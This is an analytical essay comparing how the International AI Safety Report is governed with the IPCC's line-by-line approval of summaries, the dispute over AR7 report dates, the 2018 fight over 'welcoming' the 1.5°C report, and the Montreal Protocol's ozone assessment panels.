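The earlier wording always implied more agreement than governments had given. Every edition carries a disclaimer stating, in some form, that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government backs the report by naming an expert and allowing its own name to appear. This does not commit it to any particular finding, and its diplomats can still dispute any part of the report at the next summit. The US therefore gave up very little by leaving, and the report lost less than it would have if support had meant agreement.

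The loss of US support still matters because most of the leading developers are American. A foreign delegate who cites the report in talks with US officials can no longer point out that the US government supported it. The scientific content suffered less. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2026 draft, as they had the previous one, and OpenAI joined them. Researchers at American universities helped write it. China's nominee also remained, although Zhipu was no longer listed among the company reviewers.

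Bengio's final say as chair protected the text, because American officials could only comment or leave. Under line-by-line approval, they could have held up a sentence until they got wording they liked, though diplomats might have found a weaker sentence with US support more useful than a stronger one without it.

Those rules also place a lot of trust in Bengio, who has strong and well-known opinions about the dangers of AI. A government that dislikes the findings can attribute them to his opinions. The best defence against that charge is the range of views among the people he has appointed. The 2026 writing group included Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical of many predictions about superintelligence, and Tom Davidson, who has argued that AI could greatly accelerate its own development.

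### A third edition

Neither the UK government nor Bengio's office appears to have announced another edition. The UK government promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home, and confirmed Bengio as chair only for 2025. Its page mentions "future reports" on the project's website, but this may refer to the 2026 edition.

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues suggested three organisations that could take over the report. The network of AI safety institutes was the natural successor but had an uncertain future. The OECD had done similar work for years but was somewhat exclusive. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. Moving the report to any of them would also mean that one government's testing institute no longer runs the secretariat.

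If the report follows its usual schedule, the next edition is due shortly before the 2027 Geneva summit. Until then, governments are relying on a text that quickly goes out of date. The October 2025 update described significant weaknesses in AI's ability to carry out a full cyberattack without human guidance. Six months later, Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack on its own.

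## How governments approve IPCC summaries line by line

At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, all the governments have to agree on a summary's wording, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, has the final say over the wording of the International AI Safety Report.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments, and most of its authors are academics. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts, and Working Group III ways to limit it. Each group writes a full report, often more than 1,000 pages long, a Technical Summary, and a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. A Synthesis Report then combines the three groups' main findings. Few people outside the field read the chapters, so governments concentrate on the summaries.

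### From the outline to the plenary

Governments take part from the start, deciding whether to commission a report and when it is due, and approving an outline with chapter titles and topics. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes disputes over single terms at this stage. For example, some governments have opposed the term "fossil fuel" because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

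Governments also nominate the authors, but the IPCC's Bureau, a group of climate experts elected by the member governments, selects them. The Bureau picked 721 authors from 2,858 nominees for the assessment that ended in 2023, according to *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026).

The drafts then go through three reviews. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last. For the 2013 report on physical science, 1,089 experts sent 54,677 comments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 September 2013* (2013). After the last review, the authors have about two weeks to redraft the summary. Delegates often receive the new version a day before the approval meeting, and sometimes only an hour before.

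The approval meeting, or plenary, usually lasts about a week. *The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews with participants, traces these meetings to 1990, when delegates from 35 countries spent three days on the first summary. Environmental groups and the oil and coal industries also attended and could suggest wording. The IPCC chair also tried that year to get governments to approve a synthesis of all three reports. That meeting finished a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium. The IPCC wrote line-by-line approval into its rules in 1993.

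### From the floor to a small group and back

In the plenary, the authors sit on a podium with the co-chairs of their working group. The chair opens a sentence for discussion, and delegates who want changes ask to speak. The authors explain what the sentence means and accept each proposed change, refuse it or suggest another wording. If nobody asks to speak again, the sentence is approved.

If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair can send them into a "huddle", an informal talk with the authors at the back of the room or in the corridor. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal meeting in a separate room. Two government delegates run it, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and both must stay neutral. A contact group can last for days. Any wording it agrees on goes back to the plenary, where delegates who were not in the group can still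 object.

If the group fails to agree, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes of the meeting, or the governments can agree to delete the sentence. De Pryck reports that delegations do not like seeing their country's name in a summary, so they usually ask for the disagreement to be recorded in the minutes.

The procedure worked well in a dispute in Stockholm in September 2013. Working Group I had drafted a passage on why the Earth's surface had warmed more slowly since 1998, a subject then getting a lot of press attention. The United States pointed out that the trend depended heavily on the starting year, because a strong El Niño had made 1997–98 unusually warm. With Brazil, it asked for figures for several starting years. An author replied that the full report had not evaluated them. The authors then calculated them during informal talks and proposed a footnote,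 which the plenary approved. For 15-year periods starting in 1995, 1996 and 1997, the warming rates were 0.13, 0.14 and 0.07°C per decade, so moving the start by one year could halve the trend. The footnote made the summary more informative, although its figures had not gone through the expert reviews that the rest of the report had.

### What authors can refuse

Governments may change a summary only in ways that are consistent with the underlying chapters, and the authors judge whether a change is consistent. A delegate who wants a stronger or weaker verb therefore has to find support for it in the report. According to De Pryck, the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent.

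The same rule helps a delegate who has read the report closely. In Stockholm, Saudi Arabia wanted the summary to mention that some climate models had overestimated recent warming. The authors advised against it, arguing that the research was inconclusive and that the overestimate was too small to explain the slowdown in warming. But Saudi Arabia had taken its wording from the authors' Technical Summary, so the authors could hardly call it unsupported, and the plenary included it. The next morning Germany and the UK complained that nobody had noted their objections. Saudi Arabia warned against reopening agreed text, and the sentence stayed.

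Authors can also threaten to leave. The philosopher John Broome, who worked on the 2014 Synthesis Report, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached a deal the next day.

Although authors can block false sentences, they have no way, short of resigning, to stop governments from removing true ones. An approved summary can therefore mislead even if every sentence in it is sound, because governments may have removed something important.

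### Approval and acceptance

The IPCC's fact sheet on the procedure uses "approval" only for line-by-line agreement on a summary. Governments "adopt" the longer text of a Synthesis Report section by section. They "accept" a working group's full report as a whole, meaning they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing it line by line. In Stockholm, delegates spent four days and nights on the summary and then accepted the full report without discussion.

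After acceptance, the authors may change the chapters only to fix minor errors or to make them consistent with the approved summary. The second exception is odd because it allows a summary to alter the report it summarises. The risk seems small, since any change to the summary should already have matched the chapters, and the IPCC must list the corrections in writing.

### Stockholm, 2013: the carbon budget

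The most contested part of the Stockholm summary was the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before the planet passes a given temperature. It rests on a coincidence. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps a little less heat than the one before. But as the oceans warm and take up carbon, they absorb a smaller share of new emissions, so more of each tonne stays in the air. The two effects roughly cancel out, which makes warming close to proportional to total emissions:

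T ≈ k × E

In the equation T = kE, T is the warming, E is all the carbon dioxide emitted so far and k is a constant. A 2°C limit therefore caps total emissions at 2/k, no matter when they occur. Because scientists know k only roughly, this carbon budget depends on how sure one wants to be of staying under the limit.

Governments had not asked for the carbon budget concept. For *Changing climate change*, Lahn (2020) interviewed participating scientists and found that one chapter's authors had proposed it because they wanted to add something new and relevant. Some of them had published carbon budgets in 2009, and several researchers in the field openly wanted to change how politicians set climate targets. When they presented their results to climate negotiators that year, they were told that the findings would first have to go through the IPCC. But Ken Caldeira, who had helped to establish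 the science, rejected the word "budget" because it might encourage politicians to leave the problem to their successors.

A fixed total also raises the question of who gets to emit the rest. In the plenary, China, Saudi Arabia and India said they found it hard to see why the relationship was linear. China suggested replacing "approximately linear" with "positively correlated", which was also true but would have removed the basis for calculating a budget. Britain and Ireland defended the original. China and the United States also wanted to replace "target" with "level" or "range".

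The draft stated that a "likely" chance of staying below 2°C required total emissions of less than 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Japan questioned the word "likely", and the authors explained that it meant a probability of at least 66%. The United States warned against language that might sound like a policy prescription. An informal group took the sentence away and came back with three budgets instead of one:

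| Chance of staying below 2°C | Maximum total emissions (billion tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|
| More than 33% | about 1,560 |
| More than 50% | about 1,210 |
| More than 66% | about 1,000 |

Several delegates found this more neutral, and there is a good argument that they were right. Scientists can calculate the odds, but how much risk to accept is a political choice, and in the draft that choice had already been made for the reader. With the new version, a government that wanted to keep emitting could also quote a figure 56% higher than the original without mentioning that it came with odds as low as one in three.

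The authors had expected trouble and packed the chapter with references. Colleagues outside the meeting calculated new figures whenever a delegate asked for them. According to Lahn, the countries that objected gave in on the last night, with the press conference already scheduled. The session closed at 8:12 on Friday morning, so fatigue and the deadline helped the authors this time.

A year later the concept got an even larger role in the Synthesis Report, which included a table of budgets for several temperature limits. Some developing countries asked for figures for 1.5°C. Researchers had published very little on that limit, so the authors had to construct the numbers from models designed for higher temperatures. Lahn's interviewees told him they included these figures despite the weak basis because they feared those countries would otherwise oppose the table. Politics affected the science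 more clearly here than in anything that happened to the budget in Stockholm, and the request came from countries that wanted stricter limits.

### Berlin, 2014: the missing figures

Working Group III met in Berlin in April 2014, the year before governments were due to agree a new climate treaty in Paris. Under the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries had been the first to take on quantified emission cuts. One of the main questions in the negotiations was whether the new agreement would keep this division between developed and developing countries, and the draft summary contained figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income.

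Any version of such a figure could be accurate, but each would have helped somebody in the negotiations. A populous country that has industrialised recently looks like a major emitter on a chart of annual totals, a modest one on a chart of emissions per person, and a minor one on a chart of cumulative emissions since 1850. The governments' written comments had shown how much this mattered to them. One comment reflecting the position of developed countries objected to the statement that they bore much of the responsibility, and cited a study that attributed 48% of emissions since 1850 to developing countries. China complained that the draft highlighted the years 2000 to 2010 "in a selective manner" and neglected per-person and long-term emissions.

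The plenary could not agree on the figures, so it removed them. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) reports three deleted figures and ten deleted panels, all of which had grouped countries by region or income.

Governments also cut most of the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had led the work on it with a Chinese colleague, Zou Ji. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), Stavins writes that the plenary reached the section at about ten on the Friday night. Delegates were unwilling to discuss it there, so the co-chairs set up a contact group and gave it two hours. The group removed everything that made any government uncomfortable, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings, and the plenary approved the remainder at about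 three in the morning. Stavins estimated that the section lost almost 75% of its text. Mach and colleagues measured a fall from 677 words to 233, or 66%. The figures probably differ because Mach and colleagues started from the draft that governments had reviewed, while Stavins started from that week's revised draft.

### What the participants made of it

Stavins blamed the procedure rather than the delegates. Many people in the contact group were climate negotiators asked to approve an assessment of agreements that they or their colleagues had negotiated, which he called an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". In a follow-up, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that the governments had deleted the passages because the text did not fit their negotiating positions, and had not questioned whether it was scientifically valid.

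The working group's three co-chairs replied in a letter, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They confirmed that the text had been removed because governments were unlikely to approve it, but pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final version. They also called the summary scientifically credible. The deletions did not affect the chapters or the Technical Summary, as Stavins had stressed.

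The authors' agreement is weak evidence, because Stavins had little choice. He later said in a Rainforest Journalism Fund article that refusing "would have brought down the house of cards". In the same article, Chris Field, a former member of the IPCC's Bureau, insisted that the summary was completely consistent with the science, but admitted that some statements had ended up "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements".

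Field and Stavins do not contradict each other, because Field was talking about the sentences that stayed in the summary and Stavins about the ones that were removed. A minister who read only the Berlin summary would have found nothing false in it about international cooperation, but she would have learned very little about which agreements had worked, the subject on which she most needed independent advice.

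The participants and observers also disagreed about the remedy. Stavins wanted the IPCC to stop asking negotiators to approve text of this kind and instead direct the public to the Technical Summary. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, writing in *Science*, wanted authors and governments to work together more closely, and authors to think harder in advance about how governments would read a figure.

### Counting the words

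The Berlin and Stockholm sessions are famous because they went badly or nearly did. To find out what normally happens, Mach and colleagues compared the draft and final versions of all eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The Berlin summary gained 27% in words even though its section on cooperation shrank, because the other sections grew by more and the count leaves out figures.

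They also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. Six summaries had ratios between 0.07 and 0.17, so governments and authors added about 6 to 14 words for every one they cut. The ratio was higher for two unusually tense meetings, at 0.33 for Berlin and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts.

Sensitive passages usually grew:

| Passage | Words in draft | Words in final text | Change |
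|---|---|---|---|
| Slower warming since 1998 | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Total emissions and climate targets | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Observed warming | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| "Dangerous" climate change (Working Group II) | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| International cooperation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| "Dangerous" climate change (Synthesis Report) | 156 | 0 | −100% |

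The two rows on "dangerous" climate change concern the same article of the UN climate convention. In the same year, one plenary expanded its box on the subject and another deleted its box. The topic alone therefore does not determine the outcome, and Mach and colleagues think that how the chairs run a session matters a good deal.

They counted all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. The summary's authors had made about two thirds of them before the plenary, in response to written comments. These mostly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Changes made in the plenary more often concerned policy relevance, extra examples and emphasis.

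This is useful evidence that governments don't radically rewrite the scientists' draft during the approval week, but weaker evidence that their changes do no harm. Field and three colleagues wrote the study, and they chose this summary because they knew it best. They classified the purpose of each change themselves, and none of their eleven categories was political, so a change that a government wanted for its negotiating position would have ended up under "balance" or "emphasis". Word counts don't show whether a change weakened a finding either, because a caveat that weakens a finding also makes the text longer.

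They also tested whether approval makes the summaries harder to read. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, half the summaries became easier to read and half became harder. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, one of whose authors had worked on an IPCC chapter on health, suggests that years of critical comments may teach writers to avoid clear statements. If so, the text loses clarity before the governments' last review, and a comparison that starts with the draft for that review would miss the loss.

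### 4,954 comments

The political scientists Crippa and Bayer collected all 4,954 comments that governments submitted on the draft of the 2022 summary on limiting climate change. They excluded comments that addressed several passages or made several points, corrections of grammar and the like, and comments from the European Union, which left 3,646. Research assistants then compared the draft with the revised text to see how the summary's authors had handled each comment.

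About 31% of the comments led to a change and 8% to a deletion, which amounts to well over 1,000 changes to a 40-page draft. The United States sent the most comments (540), followed by France (393), Britain (381) and Germany (241). These figures cover only the written review, not the plenary that followed.

The more surprising result concerns nationality. Because each paragraph of the summary cites the chapters behind it, Crippa and Bayer could work out which authors were responsible for it and where they worked. They then estimated

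chance of acceptance = β × share of authors from the same country + country effect + passage effect

The country effect accounts for some governments writing better comments in general, and the passage effect accounts for some paragraphs being easier to change. After both adjustments, a government still does better than usual on paragraphs where its own academics are on the team. For university academics, β is about 0.007 per percentage point of the team. British academics made up 12% of the team behind a paragraph on energy demand, for example, which raised a British comment's chance of acceptance by about 9 percentage points. The predicted chance is 43% with no academics from the same country and 63% when they make up about a third of the team. These predictions are adjusted, so they do not match the raw average of 31%. A third is a very large share for one country, so the British example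 is closer to the usual size of the effect.

Deletions followed a similar pattern, with the chance doubling from 4% to 8% across the same range, but the result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Government officials who served as authors did not clearly favour their own governments, so direct pressure is an unlikely explanation. Crippa and Bayer suggest that academics are thinking about their careers, since IPCC reports affect which research governments fund and a good relationship with a ministry can lead to appointments.

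In a survey experiment, Crippa and Bayer tested whether former IPCC authors respond differently to comments from their own government. Each participant saw six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment. Half of the comments, chosen at random, were attributed to the participant's own government. Participants were about 5 percentage points less likely to accept those comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 167 authors took part in the experiment, and Crippa and Bayer estimate that they would have needed about 400 to detect an effect of that size.

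They explain the null result by pointing out that real authors decide in teams and can check a comment against the full report, whereas the participants had to decide alone and without the report. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results, and the experiment neither confirms it nor rules it out.

In an earlier conference draft, *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2024) studied the same 2022 summary and found that governments intervene more when their economies depend heavily on carbon emissions. They also measured how much the text changed, on a scale from 0 (every character changed) to 1 (identical). The average paragraph scored 0.51 between the draft summary and the version that went to the plenary, and 0.39 between the draft summary and the final text. As with the 2014 summary on impacts, much of the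 rewriting happened before the delegates met.

### What an accepted comment proves

Government comments can improve the summary, so the 31% should not be read as the share that governments distorted. Crippa and Bayer come close to reading it that way when they treat the experts' draft as the objective version and every departure from it as political. In one of their own examples, the United States asked why solar power had only 3% of the electricity market when wind had 6%, although the world had about the same capacity of each. The IPCC authors improved the caption by explaining that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity as solar panels of the same capacity.

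Other accepted comments are harder to judge. India asked the authors to "delete the word 'potential'" from a paragraph, and they did. The deletion could have corrected an error or removed a necessary caveat. To show distortion, a researcher would have to compare the old and new sentences with the underlying chapter and decide which summarised it better. Neither research team made this comparison.

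The nationality effect also has an innocent explanation. A country with strong energy researchers is likely to have some of them on the energy chapter, and its government can ask others to help with its comments on that chapter. Those comments will then be better than the same government's comments on, say, farming. The country effect doesn't control for this difference, because it captures only the average quality of a government's comments. Crippa and Bayer found that the length, readability and technicality of the comments made no difference to the result, but none of these measures whether a comment is right.

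The draft is not perfectly neutral either. The scientists who brought the carbon budget into the 2013 report had political aims, and scrutiny from governments forced them to state the odds explicitly. De Pryck thinks most government comments make a summary clearer and some give the authors a much-needed "reality check".

### Ownership and its price

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that it makes the findings hard for governments to disown. In Stockholm, Saudi Arabia called the statement that warming was "unequivocal" alarmist and asked for it to be qualified. It got no support and eventually accepted the sentence unchanged. Once an oil exporter has agreed to those words, its negotiators can't easily dispute them at the next climate conference, as they could if scientists had published the sentence on their own authority.

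Approval also gives a say to countries with few authors. Across the last two assessments, the United States, Germany and Britain supplied about a third of the people who drafted the summaries. In the plenary, developing countries can challenge how the rest of the world has framed the problem. But to do so, a delegation needs staff who have read the report. In an IPCC survey, nearly a third of the developing and transition countries that replied had not reviewed any of the reports from two assessments, compared with one in eight developed countries.

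Approval gives governments only limited ownership of the findings. After governments approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, the United States stated in the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings, and it later joined three oil-producing countries in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks. The IPCC also can't be sure that a government's approval influences the politicians who make the laws. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* notes that researchers know surprisingly little about how well members of parliament understand the summaries.

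Approval does the most harm where the findings concern the governments themselves. It worked fairly well for the physics of the carbon budget, because the authors had a calculation to defend and the objecting countries could only argue about how to present it. It failed for the record of international agreements, where governments were the subject of the assessment. According to De Pryck, authors also look for governments' "red lines" before the plenary and sometimes censor themselves. None of the studies could count these omissions, because comparing drafts doesn't reveal sentences that were never written.

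Two other environmental assessments have copied the IPCC's procedure, but the UN's scientific panel on AI has decided against it. If an AI panel did use the procedure, its disputes would probably be more like the ones in Berlin than those in Stockholm, because a chart of dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards by country would sort governments much as the income groups did.

Several researchers have proposed a compromise: the IPCC would keep the approved summary but either draw more attention to the Technical Summary or leave the most political questions to a separate body that governments don't control. Readers would then get the findings that governments had removed. But negotiators who quoted those findings could not say that the other side's government had agreed to them.

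## When IPCC reports are due and how climate negotiators receive them

A government that fails to change a sentence at an IPCC plenary can still limit the report's influence on the UN climate talks. It can hold out for a later delivery date, so that the report arrives after the decision it could have informed. Governments have argued over the dates of the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report since January 2024. A government can also object to the verb the climate conference uses to acknowledge the report, as happened in December 2018 with the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming.

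### The 2028 deadline

Under the Paris Agreement, governments review the world's progress on climate change every five years in a global stocktake, whose results should guide their next national targets. When the first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023, governments invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with later ones. The second ends in November 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the dispute describes the second stocktake's three phases: collecting information from November 2026, a technical assessment from June 2027 to June 2028, and a political phase in which governments decide what to conclude.

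Most governments want all three working groups to finish in time. PINA, a Pacific news service, listed European countries, Japan, Türkiye, the small island states and most Latin American and least developed countries among the supporters. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya as opponents. South Africa, Algeria and several other developing countries have often backed them. Saudi Arabia and India would let the physical science report appear in 2028 but move the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change to 2029.

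The main argument for 2028 is relevance. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics and supports the earlier dates, recalls that IPCC authors attended workshops during the first stocktake and challenged countries' arguments. Australia pointed out that IPCC reports allow countries with few climate scientists to take part in international meetings.

The opponents say the earlier dates would shut out some of those same countries. Each country's officials have to coordinate its comments on every draft, and the reviews of different reports would overlap or follow one another closely. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's IPCC representative, also said that developing countries would not have enough time to conduct and publish research. Saudi Arabia and Russia add that the IPCC does not exist to serve the stocktake.

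India argued that even if the current reports were ready in 2027, the next set would miss the 2033 stocktake, a problem that an agreement on 2028 would not solve. Stocktakes come every five years, but the last two assessment cycles each took more than six. The IPCC has known about this mismatch since at least 2017. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that the IPCC considered five-year cycles, ten-year cycles with an update halfway, and special reports written for each stocktake, but that the task group working on the question deadlocked.

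### Whether 2028 is a rush

Luxembourg argued in 2025 that the proposed dates were not rushed compared with the Fifth Assessment, which it considered the proper comparison because the pandemic had delayed the Sixth. The IPCC's own record gives the other side some support:

| Assessment | Start of cycle | Last working group report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | April 2002 | May 2007 | 5 years 1 month |
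| Fifth | April 2008 | April 2014 | 6 years |
| Sixth | October 2015 | April 2022 | 6 years 6 months |
| Seventh, co-chairs' revised proposal | July 2023 | September 2028 | 5 years 2 months |
| Seventh, Saudi and Indian proposal | July 2023 | July 2029 | 6 years |

The co-chairs' proposal allows ten months less than the Fifth Assessment took, and the Saudi and Indian proposal allows exactly the same time. Climate Analytics (2025) gets about six and a half years, much like the previous two cycles, because it counts the whole cycle, through the Synthesis Report in 2029. Saint Kitts and Nevis made a better argument for the earlier dates, that this cycle has fewer special reports than the Sixth. The Fourth Assessment was just as quick, but its authors had far less research to read.

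It is less clear that a longer timetable would help countries with few experts. IPCC authors are volunteers, and Joy Pereira, a co-chair of Working Group III, warned that some would lose interest if the work dragged on. Small island states such as Vanuatu have very few experts, yet they mostly want the earlier dates. Extra months would help the officials who review drafts, but they would help researchers in developing countries only if the cut-off date for new studies also moved. In Lima in October 2025, India suggested leaving the cut-off where it was.

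De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but she also thought some of the points about inclusivity were legitimate. The same coalition can obstruct and raise legitimate concerns. Saudi Arabia and Russia are major oil exporters with an obvious reason to keep a report on cutting emissions out of the stocktake, while Kenya's complaints about workload have been specific and consistent.

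### From Hangzhou to Singapore

In every earlier assessment cycle, governments agreed on the report dates within two years of the start. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, but meetings in Istanbul and Sofia in 2024 ended without agreement on dates for its three reports. In Hangzhou in February 2025, delegates agreed on the reports' outlines but still not on the dates, even though the session ran more than 30 hours over time.

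In Lima the co-chairs offered longer review periods and moved the last two approval meetings back to July and September 2028. Many supporters of the original dates accepted this, and Grenada called it "a compromise of a compromise", as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Saudi Arabia and India still wanted 2029. Russia suggested postponing the stocktake instead.

IPCC chair Jim Skea left the timetable off the provisional agenda for the March 2026 meeting in Bangkok because he saw no sign of flexibility. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, India and others insisted on discussing it that week. Their insistence fits poorly with the charge that they only wanted to stall. Governments that favoured the earlier dates replied that several small island states had stayed at home because the timetable wasn't on the agenda. So each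 side accused the other of excluding poor countries, and Skea closed the item without a decision.

In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed seven proposals to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

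Under all four options, the physical science report arrives before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, but the other two reports do not. The governments are therefore disagreeing about which of those two should arrive in the last few months, when ministers and negotiators write the conclusions. Option 2 is the obvious compromise, but it would leave out the report on limiting climate change, which was the subject of the Berlin dispute.

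Skea suspended the Addis Ababa session without a decision on the dates or the budget. The two had become linked because some governments thought certain budget proposals favoured a particular timetable. Without a budget, the IPCC secretariat would have had no authority from January to spend the money it already held, even on author meetings.

The latest session took place online from 1 to 3 December 2026 and ended early the next morning. Governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and postponed talks on the timetable again, until a meeting in Singapore in March. In the IPCC's press release, Skea praised the "constructive tone". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the release "misleading" because work could continue only "under very difficult conditions".

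More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it difficult for them to join the December session online. Fewer than ten managed to take part, according to a negotiator from Chad cited in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), which is evidence of unequal capacity among countries.

Skea said in April that finishing in 2028 required a decision by the end of 2026. The authors have so far kept to a schedule that would allow a 2028 finish, but that date now looks doubtful. Because the IPCC decides by consensus, each meeting that ends without agreement helps the governments that want later dates. No government can delay the International AI Safety Report in this way, and it came out days before the summits in Seoul and Paris.

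If the reports miss the stocktake, governments will still have other evidence, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on emissions. But governments don't approve those reports line by line, so they are easier to dismiss. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, expects timely IPCC reports to put more pressure on governments but not to change their "fundamental calculations of interest". The 1.5°C report supports his view, since it met opposition even though it arrived on time and every government had approved it.

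### Four countries against one verb

At the 2015 Paris conference, the climate negotiators themselves had invited the IPCC to deliver that special report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on how emissions would have to change to stay within that limit. Governments approved its summary in South Korea in October 2018. Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* notes that the United States and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections at that meeting. According to the summary, keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

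Two months later the annual climate conference met in Katowice, Poland. Its scientific advisory body had a draft text that merely noted the report. At the body's closing session, the Maldives, speaking for the small island states, led a push to "welcome" the report instead. The European Union, the least developed countries and many others agreed, according to Climate Code Red (2018), a climate blog that relayed the Guardian's reporting. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused. The argument lasted two and a half hours. The body works by consensus, so the four objections blocked the change.

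Neither verb creates a legal duty but, as in UN resolutions, only "welcome" expresses approval. The US State Department said that welcoming this report "would denote endorsement", which the United States had not given. Supporters wanted "welcome" for the same reason. According to Dawn's *Climate talks pause as battle over key science report looms* (2018), they aimed to make the report a benchmark for future action.

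The difference between welcoming a report and noting it would matter most in later negotiations. Suppose a small island state proposes that the next decision call for a 45% cut by 2030. Its delegate can say that governments have already approved of the source if the conference welcomed the report, but if the conference only noted it, an opponent can reply that governments never took a view.

### Approval without endorsement

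The American delegate in Katowice repeated his government's caveat from October that approval did not imply endorsement. This position is reasonably coherent, because a government can accept that a summary reflects the underlying chapters and still doubt the research, or accept the research and refuse to act on it.

Line-by-line approval therefore gives negotiators less than its supporters hope, because a government can still dispute what standing the report should have in the talks. But the small island states had good reason to complain, because the four countries could have challenged any sentence in October, and the conference was now refusing to express approval of a report it had requested.

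Saudi Arabia's negotiator, Ayman Shasly, blamed the small island states. He told Carbon Brief that everyone had agreed on a clean text in the negotiating rooms and that the islands should have objected there, before the closing session. He had a point about procedure, but his account explains only why the argument happened so late, not why the four countries could not accept the stronger verb.

### What the conference welcomed

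The advisory body ended its session with no agreed text on the report, so the four countries did not get "note" either. A week later, the full conference adopted a compromise in its closing decision. The decision used the supporters' verb, "welcome", but only for the report's "timely completion", and invited countries to use the information in the report.

The advisory body returned to the subject in Bonn in June 2019. It thanked the IPCC and the scientists, noted that governments had views on how to strengthen knowledge about 1.5°C of warming, and ended its discussion without adopting the report's figures for cutting emissions.

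Those figures appeared in a conference decision two years later, the Glasgow Climate Pact of November 2021. In it, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around mid-century. The numbers match those in the 2018 summary, although the passage does not name the report. The pact also welcomed the newest IPCC report, on physical science, without qualification.

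The fight over "welcome" did not keep the findings out for good, and it is unclear whether it delayed them. By 2021 the United States had a new president who supported climate action, and the British hosts had made 1.5°C the theme of the conference, so governments might not have included the figures in a decision until Glasgow even if they had welcomed the report outright at Katowice. The Glasgow pact did not require any one country to cut its emissions by 45%. At the end of the first stocktake in 2023, governments replaced that figure with newer ones from the Sixth Assessment Report, including a 43% cut in all greenhouse gases by 2030 from 2019 levels. They had those numbers because the Sixth Assessment had finished nine months earlier.

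## The ozone panels: assessments that governments do not approve

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, governments have much less room to delay or edit the science than at the IPCC. Article 6 obliges the parties (the countries that have joined) to review the treaty's controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report. The parties choose the panels' questions but don't approve their reports.

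According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 assessment's projection that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

### Three panels

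The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out which uses of a chemical the world can give up, how soon and at what cost.

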